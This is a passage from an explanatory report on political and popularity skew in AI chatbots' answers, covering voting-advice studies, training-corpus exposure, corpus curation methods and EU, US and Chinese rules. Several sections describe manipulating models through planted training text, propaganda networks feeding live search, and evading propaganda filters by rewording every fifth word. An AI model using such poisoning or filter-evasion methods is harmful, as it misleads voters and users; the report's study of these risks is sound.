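The most detailed follow-up, Atkinson and Saproza's *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), used data on 6,022 Germans who had voted in the federal election of February 2025. A survey had recorded their positions on taxes and spending, immigration, and climate change, each on a scale from 1 to 11, and how much they cared about each issue. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash these numbers in files of 20 voters and asked it which party each person should vote for.

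They compared its answers with a simple formula of the type that voting aids use. It picks the party with the smallest value of

Σ wᵢ |xᵢ − zᵢ|,

where xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, zᵢ is the party's position according to political scientists, and wᵢ is the issue's importance to the voter.

Gemini chose the same party as the formula for just under 70% of voters. But it recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of all voters, compared with 19% under the formula, and the far-left Die Linke to 2%, compared with 5%. The extra AfD recommendations mostly went to people whom the formula had matched with the conservative CDU/CSU or the free-market FDP, while most of those who lost a Die Linke match got the centre-left SPD instead. As in the Netherlands, when the model chose a different party from the formula, it usually chose one on the same side of the political spectrum.

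Even so, just over half of the voters would have ended up with a party closer to their views on the three issues than the one they had voted for, and about 12% with one further away. The gain was largest for people with little education or interest in politics, who would probably benefit most from a voting aid but rarely use one. Skewed advice may therefore still help some people find a party that better matches their views, at least on these three issues, although voters have many other reasons for choosing a party.

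Atkinson and Saproza list possible causes without testing them. The AfD may appear more often in the training text because journalists and academics write about it so much. Gemini may also place the parties differently from the experts. If it places the CDU/CSU at a more moderate position on immigration than the experts do, it will recommend the AfD to more opponents of immigration.

Another possibility is that Gemini follows a "directional" logic, in which a voter should support the party that pushes hardest towards their side. Suppose positions on immigration run from −5 to +5, with 0 as neutral. A voter at +1 is closest to a moderate party at +1, but the simplest directional rule multiplies the voter's position by the party's, so the moderate party scores 1 and a radical party at +4 scores 4. Under that rule the radical party scores highest for every voter on its side of zero, however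 mild their views. This would produce a vacuum cleaner effect even if the training text had no skew.

Neither prominence nor the directional rule explains the German results very well. The directional rule would explain why right-wing voters went to the AfD, but it also predicts that left-wing voters would go to Die Linke rather than the more moderate SPD. Prominence would explain the SPD's gains over Die Linke, but probably not the AfD's over the CDU/CSU, which has governed Germany for much of its post-war history and is unlikely to appear in less text than the AfD. The Dutch winners were also a radical party on the right and a large mainstream one on the left. The causes may differ between the two sides, or models may be wrong about what some parties stand for.

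The input was also unlike a normal conversation. Few people rate their own opinions from 1 to 11, and when a model handles 20 voters at once, one answer may affect the next.

### Denmark, Hungary and the smallest parties

Researchers in Denmark tested models from the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral and Qwen on fictitious voters, built from real candidates' answers to an election questionnaire. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), the models recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some never put the Conservatives, the Denmark Democrats or Venstre first. Venstre has led several Danish governments, so its low ranking is unlikely to be due to a lack of text about it. The researchers supplied no background information and tested what the models had already learned,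 which suggests that recommendations can be uneven without live search.

The Danish study also asked the models for their own views. All the models were in the centre or to the left of it, close to the Social Democrats and a green party called The Alternative, but neither party is among the three that the models recommended too often. In the Netherlands and Germany, models recommended far-right parties more than a fair match would have, although most tests of models' own opinions find a left lean. Making a model's opinions centrist might therefore leave its voting advice as skewed as before.

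In Hungary, outdated knowledge seems to be a large part of the problem. In March 2026, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a campaign group, tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini using voter profiles that exactly matched party positions. Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT never recommended Tisza, the main opposition party, to the voter who agreed with it on everything, and mentioned it in only 20% of those answers. Half of the answers named the Democratic Coalition, a small party with little chance of entering parliament, as the closest match, and all of them included parties that were not running. Simon's *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* reports that Tisza had become a major party only in 2024 and went on to win a two-thirds majority.

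Any web search in March 2026 would have turned up Tisza, so ChatGPT's answers probably came from older training text. Gemini clearly had information about the party, because it gave Tisza a percentage 90% of the time when researchers asked how closely a voter matched each party. Yet when they asked for advice on behalf of the Tisza voter, it identified Tisza as the best match only 10% of the time. For a Fidesz voter, it identified Fidesz, then in government, every time. The researchers ran each prompt ten times, so 10% is a single answer, but the difference between one in ten and ten in ten is too large to dismiss as chance.

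Thin coverage in the training data should have its clearest effect on parties that exist in only one town. Beeble's *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, an article by a software vendor, reports that the Dutch data protection authority tested five chatbots before the 2026 municipal elections, and that fewer than 1% of their recommendations named a specific local party. Such parties often win a considerable share of the local vote. A model might recommend a national party because of old text about it, but a party formed over a local issue may hardly appear in the corpus at all.

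### Whether chatbots give this advice to real users

All the European tests pushed chatbots to give a ranking or make a choice, so ordinary users may get vaguer answers. OpenAI announced before the 2024 US election that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates, even when asked. However, Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tried would usually name a party if pressed.

For the US midterms of November 2026, the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 people in five states put the same questions to ChatGPT in their own accounts. Two language models judged the answers and found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant was mostly in what the answers emphasised. With ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on, answers moved towards the user's own party by a small amount, 0.10 standard deviations on average. Both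 outright recommendations came with memory on.

Other tests found chatbots more willing to give voting advice. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that chatbots were recommending candidates. In NPR's own test, four out of five chatbots listed candidates to vote for when pushed, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the report, which also covered errors about voting deadlines, while Microsoft and Meta replied with general statements.

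Refusing to give voting advice doesn't necessarily protect the user. In the Hungarian test, chatbots often began by declining to advise, then discussed at length which parties fitted the voter's opinions. If that discussion leaves out the party that fits best, it may have much the same effect as a bad recommendation, and the cautious opening could make the discussion more convincing.

### Does exposure drive the choice?

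Researchers can count how often a name such as the PVV appears in the training text of open models, but not in ChatGPT's. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens of the text used to train two Olmo 3 models and counted how often the names of people, places, organisations, works of art and products occurred. From a random sample of each type, the study kept the 200 names with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest, 2,000 in all.

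They then asked the models three times which name in each pair was more popular, and used the majority answers to rank the names. The table shows how closely this ranking followed the number of mentions, averaged over the five types. It also shows how closely views of each subject's Wikipedia page followed the number of mentions. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

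| Names compared | Wikipedia page views | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| The 1,000 with the fewest mentions | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| The 1,000 with the most mentions | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

The sample contains only extremes, which inflates the figures in the first row. A model that could tell the famous half from the obscure half, but ordered each half at random, would already have a correlation of about 0.75. The other two rows are more informative. They show a moderate relationship among well-known names and a weaker one among obscure names, and in both the models followed the mentions more closely than Wikipedia's readers did.

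Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements match exposure better than they match popularity on Wikipedia. Their published correlations don't quite test this, because all of them are with exposure and none is between the models' judgements and Wikipedia popularity. The correlations also can't establish that the mentions caused the judgements. Famous things get more mentions, but a model might learn that they are famous in other ways, such as from a sentence that calls a singer world-famous.

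The results do bear on products and places. For the larger model, the correlation across all names was 0.86 for places and 0.72 for products. Among the least-mentioned products it was 0.48, compared with 0.14 for the least-mentioned people. A little extra text about an obscure product may therefore affect the model more than extra text about an obscure person. The exact figures are uncertain because each group had 200 names.

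*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) finds that models tend to prefer the more popular answer to multiple-choice questions, a task closer to making a choice than judging popularity is. In two of its datasets, nearly half or more of the correct answers were obscure, so this preference would often lead a model to the wrong one. The paper also measures how familiar each name is to a model, using the average log-probability that the model gives to the name's tokens when no question is given. Across 22 models, familiarity had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with Wikipedia page views.

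In Graf and colleagues' experiment on brands, ordinary training on dialogues removed most of a planted preference for one company over another. But the Olmo models had also been through post-training, and what they treated as popular still followed the corpus. The influence of popularity could be harder to remove because millions of ordinary mentions support it, whereas a planted preference contradicts or goes beyond the rest of the text. Developers also have less reason to try to remove it, because knowing what is popular is often useful.

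Popularity is some evidence of quality, so a tourist who asks for a hotel may be happy with a famous one. But popularity is a much worse guide when someone has described what they want in detail, as the invented Dutch voters had. The American tilt in travel recommendations falls in between. The United States is a popular destination, but a person's request for quiet villages and good trains is better information than the number of pages about Florida. For news sources, live search adds another selection to the one already made by the corpus. The audit of Latvia's election found that the search selection depends on the language of the question, so two people in the same city asking in different languages could get quite different reading lists on the same subject.

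## What can developers and regulators do about it?

Developers can try to correct a skew before training, during it, or when a chatbot searches the web. Changing the corpus deals with the cause, but checking that it worked requires training at least two models and comparing them. Changes to live search are cheap and quick to test, but they don't change what the model has already learned. Only China's government regulates what training text may contain. The EU requires developers to describe their training data, and the US government sets conditions on the models it buys.

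### Searching the crawl for propaganda

A developer can keep known propaganda out of a corpus by blocking websites or by searching for particular wording and removing the text that contains it. Large developers already know how to block websites. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company filtered out sites that persistently infringe copyright, using the US government's list of notorious piracy markets as a signal. It could do the same with a list of propaganda sites, but the summary doesn't mention such a list.

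A blocklist should work fairly well against the Pravda network, whose 88 websites are known, but it would work badly against official Chinese wording, which has spread far beyond official sites. Blocking every known government and news site in the Chinese part of CulturaX would remove about 40 documents, including football results and weather reports, for every one that Waight and colleagues matched to state media. It would still leave 88% of the matches in the corpus.

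Searching for a government's wording would catch copies of its texts on other sites, but also critics and historians who quote official speeches at length. It requires a large collection of the government's texts to compare against, which researchers have for China but not for most countries. It is also easy to evade. The method Waight and colleagues used looks for shared runs of five words, so a propagandist who has a language model change every fifth word would leave nothing to match.

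Adding scripted news to Llama 2's training made its answers more favourable to the Chinese government, so removing such text should make a model's answers somewhat less favourable. Nobody seems to have published a test of such removal on a full pretraining corpus.

### Giving some sources less weight

Developers can also keep a source but use it less, by sampling only part of it or repeating it fewer times than other sources. If 64% of the political documents in a corpus lean left and the rest lean right, counting each left-leaning document 0.56 times would give the two sides equal weight.

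Down-weighting looks much less promising against planted claims. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, cutting the largest dose of planted text by nine tenths would have done almost nothing to reduce its effect, and cutting the remaining text by another nine tenths would still have left more than half of the effect on the base model. Down-weighting probably works better on ordinary political text, because text from the other side offsets its influence.

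van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, describe a way of setting weights by hand. They built the corpus for GPT-NL, a Dutch language model funded by the Dutch government. Reviewers read samples from each dataset and judged the risk that it would harm the model, for example through offensive language or personal information. The developers generally repeat high-risk datasets less often, and they publish the risk levels with the data. The paper doesn't compare models trained with and without these weights.

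### Adding text that is missing

Adding text avoids the side effects of filters, but under-represented languages usually have little text to add. Burkert and colleagues found a logarithmic relationship between web text and translation quality. If it is causal, doubling a language's share of the corpus would bring only about 30% of the improvement from a tenfold increase.

Some developers therefore create training text. Van Oort and colleagues used a translation program to turn English and Spanish YouTube transcripts into 6.2 billion tokens of Dutch, about a sixth of all the Dutch in their corpus. OpenAI also reports using models to generate data for languages in which specialised text is scarce. A model can learn Dutch grammar and vocabulary from translated text, but the people talking in it are still mostly American, British or Spanish YouTubers, so the translations increase the corpus's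 share of Dutch without adding much about the Netherlands.

Dialects need extra care because a language filter may discard them before they reach the corpus. Van Oort and colleagues noticed that their filter could rate dialects as "less Dutch", so people read examples near the cut-off and adjusted the cut-off for each dataset. Checking by hand is feasible for a few dozen collections, but not for the millions of websites in Common Crawl.

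### Corpora built from chosen sources

Developers can build a corpus from sources they have picked instead of correcting a crawl. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the Paris company Pleias, made the largest attempt and describe it in *Common Corpus*. Their corpus has about 2 trillion tokens of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed, including 407 billion tokens of government, legal and financial documents and 283 billion of computer code. It differs greatly from a web crawl, with less than 2% of pages overlapping when the team compared it with the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb.

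But Langlais and colleagues chose their sources for legal reasons, not for balance, and using only text that anyone may reuse skews the corpus in other ways. Governments and scientists publish a lot of such text, while living novelists and newspapers publish very little. Nearly 85% of the scientific documents are in English. Many of the books and newspapers are from the 18th and 19th centuries. The team trained a classifier to find the most offensive passages in them, but removing those passages doesn't add modern opinions. According to van Oort and colleagues, most of the roughly 8 billion Dutch tokens in Common Corpus come from text that is about 140 years old, written decades before Dutch women could vote.

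The Dutch part of the GPT-NL corpus is more recent but also lopsided.

| Source of Dutch text in the GPT-NL corpus | Billion tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal council documents | 14.1 | 39% |
| Other Dutch government, parliament and court documents | 9.1 | 25% |
| Machine-translated YouTube transcripts | 6.2 | 17% |
| Old books, newspapers and archives | 4.1 | 11% |
| Sentences generated from Wikidata | 1.3 | 4% |
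| Web pages | 0.04 | 0.1% |
| Other, mostly EU and Belgian documents | 1.6 | 4% |

Nearly two thirds of this text comes from Dutch public bodies. Council papers may cover the main parties more evenly than the web does, since every party with seats takes part in the debates, but people without seats hardly appear. Van Oort and colleagues left out Wikipedia because its licence could require them to release the model on the same terms. They started with 2.8 billion tokens of Dutch web pages marked with a Creative Commons licence and kept about 40 million.

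To make up for the lack of recent text, the GPT-NL developers also train on about 25 billion Dutch tokens from news publishers and other partners. They can't release this data, so outsiders can't check the most up-to-date text.

The other drawback is size. Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that their corpus is only large enough for small models. Their 1.2-billion-parameter model nearly matched Google's Gemma 3 1B on a grammar test (0.797 against 0.799) but did worse at choosing the right ending for a story (0.526 against 0.594). EleutherAI trained larger models, with 7 billion parameters, on the Common Pile, which contains 8 terabytes of openly licensed text. They performed about as well as leading models trained on similar amounts of unlicensed text. In a smaller comparison, models trained on the Common Pile still did worse than those trained on FineWeb, which EleutherAI attributes to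 FineWeb's builders having more text to choose from. None of these tests measured political slant.

### Labelling text with its source

A developer could start each training document with its web address, so that the model can learn which claims come from which sources. This adds only a few tokens per document. The addresses are easy to get, because Common Crawl records them and Langlais and colleagues supply them for the vast majority of their corpus.

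Suppose 100 documents describe an event in a small town. Ninety come from a propaganda network and give a false account, while ten come from local reporters and give the true one. Without source labels, a well-trained model gives the false account a probability of 90%. If each document is labeled with its web address, the model can learn that the false account follows the network's addresses and the true one follows the reporters'. But a user's question doesn't include an address, so the model averages over the sources and returns to 90%, unless the developer adds a trusted address to the prompt or trains the assistant to answer as trusted sources would. The developer still has to decide which sources to trust, but labels may make it possible to change that decision without retraining the whole model.

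The experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggests that models can learn to absorb more from text labelled as reliable. The effect was small, and the labels separated true from false text perfectly. Web addresses would separate them much less well, since official Chinese phrases also appear on machine manufacturers' websites.

### Blocking sites in live search

A search provider can remove a site from a chatbot's results within hours, without changing the model. How much this helps depends on how many of the false answers came from the blocked site. In Alyukov and colleagues' audit, blocking the whole Pravda network would have prevented at most four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, and fewer if other pages repeated the same claims.

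Blocking also can't stop the kind of attack Guerra and colleagues simulated, in which someone publishes a new page on a subject nobody else has covered, because a new site isn't on any blocklist yet. Openly Russian state media, the main problem in the Latvian audit, would be easy to block, but a user who asks what the Russian foreign ministry announced yesterday has a good reason to see its website. Labeling such sites as state-run seems better than hiding them.

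### Checking that answers agree across languages

Anyone can ask a chatbot the same question in several languages and look for differences, without access to its training data. Differences are a useful warning sign of possible bias, but training a model to remove them could do harm.

Suppose a judge scores answers about a government from 0 (hostile) to 10 (favourable), and a model trained without state media would score 5 in every language. Adding state media to the training data raises the score to 8 in Chinese and 5.5 in English. If the developer then trains the model to give consistent answers across languages, both scores might settle at 6.75. The gap between the languages would disappear, but the average influence of state media would stay the same, and its effect on English answers would grow from 0.5 points to 1.75. An auditor who measured only the gap would wrongly conclude that the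 problem had been solved.

The developer could instead train the model so that its Chinese answers match its English ones. That would remove most of the influence in this example, but it would also make English-language text the standard for everyone, including on subjects where English-language coverage is thin or unfair. Sometimes the answers should differ, because the facts depend on the country, as with the right age for a vaccine dose. A model that gave American ages in every language would pass a test of agreement between languages, even though some of its answers would be wrong.

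### What the EU makes developers disclose

The EU's AI Act requires summaries of training content, which follow an official form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) names copyright holders as the main beneficiaries, but says the summaries may also help companies assess how diverse the data is and help researchers study a model's limitations.

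The form's most useful field for studying bias is a list of websites. Providers must name the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by how much content they took. Small companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Under the 10% rule, a provider that crawled 10 million domains would have to name a million, enough to check which state broadcasters, partisan sites and major newspapers are included.

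Even a perfect list would leave large gaps. It would not show how much text came from each site or how often the developer repeated it. The European Commission decided not to require the exact mix of sources, to protect trade secrets. For licensed text, providers must state only whether they used any and of what type. Pages that a chatbot finds through live search are exempt unless the model learns from them, although the Commission acknowledges in its notice that they may significantly influence answers. The list also covers only crawling by the provider or on its behalf. A provider that took all its web text from Common Crawl could leave the list empty and would only have to name Common Crawl as a dataset.

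In practice, the summaries contain even less. In the field for websites, OpenAI lists categories such as patent repositories, legal resources and "region-specific portals". It describes the corpus as "multilingual, with strong English coverage", which would fit one that is 50% or 90% English.

Compliance has improved. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* found only four public summaries of training content and a similar document from Microsoft, and nothing from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. All six have since published some. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after enforcement began. The office can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers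 have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

AIAL gives its best grades mostly to small developers with open data. Pleias, for example, has an A+ for both transparency and usefulness. This shows that a developer who wants to write an informative summary can do so with the form.

In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the European think tank Open Future blames part of the problem on the form itself. It had proposed exact figures for the size and composition of datasets, but the AI Office chose broad ranges. Better figures would still help only if someone used them. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare disclosure rules for AI with nutrition labels on food and argue that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work.

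### Neutrality rules in the United States

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, a White House executive order from July 2025, applies to the language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", which includes acknowledging uncertainty. The order's main target is diversity, equity and inclusion policies. One of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings because of how its developer had trained it.

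The order bars developers from "intentionally" encoding partisan judgements in a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This rule doesn't seem to cover a partisan lean that a model picked up from the web without anyone wanting it. But the order also requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and an agency could read that as covering any lean, whatever its origin.

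The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending and management, turned the order into instructions for buyers. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies to request at least four things from vendors: a usage policy, a document describing the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for the results of the vendor's bias tests, such as tests using paired political prompts, and in some cases for comparisons between languages. The memo does not specifically require vendors to disclose which sources they trained on or in what proportions.

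Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter applying the memo. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract and have to pay the costs of shutting the model down. The memo exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

Hickok (2026), writing for the legal publication Lawfare, criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The complaint about self-evaluation is serious because results depend heavily on the choice of test. A vendor whose model does well on one test of even-handedness and badly on a stricter one, as GPT-5.5 did, could report only the first result without saying anything false.

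### Rules on the training text in China

China regulates training data directly. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers that serve the Chinese public to use data from lawful sources and to improve its accuracy, objectivity and diversity. The measures also require the services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power.

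Under a technical document from February 2024, providers had to sample each source before collecting text from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample was illegal or "unhealthy" information. Those categories include political content that the government forbids, so a foreign newspaper that often criticises the Communist Party could fail the test even if its reporting was accurate. Providers would then have to exclude its sports pages and science reports as well.

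Censors have already deleted text from the Chinese web, and these checks add a second round of censorship to the corpus. They also show that a government can require developers to audit every source against a numerical threshold. A democracy that wanted politically balanced corpora would need a similar power, which a later government could use to enforce a different definition of balance.

### What should developers aim for?

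Some people think developers should engineer political balance. Their best argument is that developers already choose what a model is trained on. Dolma 3's builders gave some mathematical text about eight times the weight of ordinary web text, so it is hard to see why adjusting the weights for politics would be illegitimate interference. Leaving the political mix alone is also a choice, and it favours whoever writes most online. A political lean may be more troubling in a chatbot than in a newspaper, because newspaper readers usually know which side their paper is on.

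Giving opposing views equal shares of the training text can misrepresent the facts. Suppose 9,900 documents accept that a historical famine happened and 100 deny it. To balance them, the developer would have to include each denial 99 times. Similarly, an extreme opinion held by one person in a thousand would get as much text as the view it opposes. Supporters of balance can reply that they want it only for disputes about values, but many political disputes also involve facts, such as whether immigration lowers wages, and someone has to decide which parts to balance. The US executive order requires both truth and neutrality but gives no rule for cases in which an accurate answer helps one party.

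Others therefore want developers to document the corpus instead of balancing it. People who disagree about how much conservative text a corpus should contain can still agree on how much it does contain. Someone who dislikes the mix can then choose another model or, if the corpus is open, build a different one. EleutherAI makes part of this case, arguing that people have a right to understand how the technologies that affect them work, and that disclosure helps even when a company won't release the data.

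Documentation doesn't change a model's answers, however. A voter who asks a chatbot which party to support won't look up its sources first. The case for documentation depends on journalists, researchers and competitors reading the figures and putting pressure on developers, and they would need much more exact figures than most companies now publish. Even exact figures wouldn't show how a model behaves after post-training, but without them nobody outside the company can check a claim to have balanced the corpus.

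A third position is that the corpus matters less than what the assistant does with it, and that an assistant should present the range of reasonable views whatever its training data contained. OpenAI's Model Spec takes roughly this approach. It is practical because developers can test answers directly and correct them without building a new corpus. Users who disagree can each see their own view described fairly alongside opposing views. The approach also covers slants from every source, including raters and live search.

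However, a model can describe a view well only if it has learned enough about it. If the corpus has 50,000 documents defending one position and 50 defending another, the assistant may give each a paragraph and still make the second sound weak. The developer also has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include, which raises the argument about balance again. Some requests can't be answered with a range of views. When someone asks for one party to vote for, the assistant has to refuse or choose. It could base the choice on the parties' own programmes, supplied with the question, which would help small and new parties that the corpus barely mentions. Someone would still have to make sure every party's programme was included.
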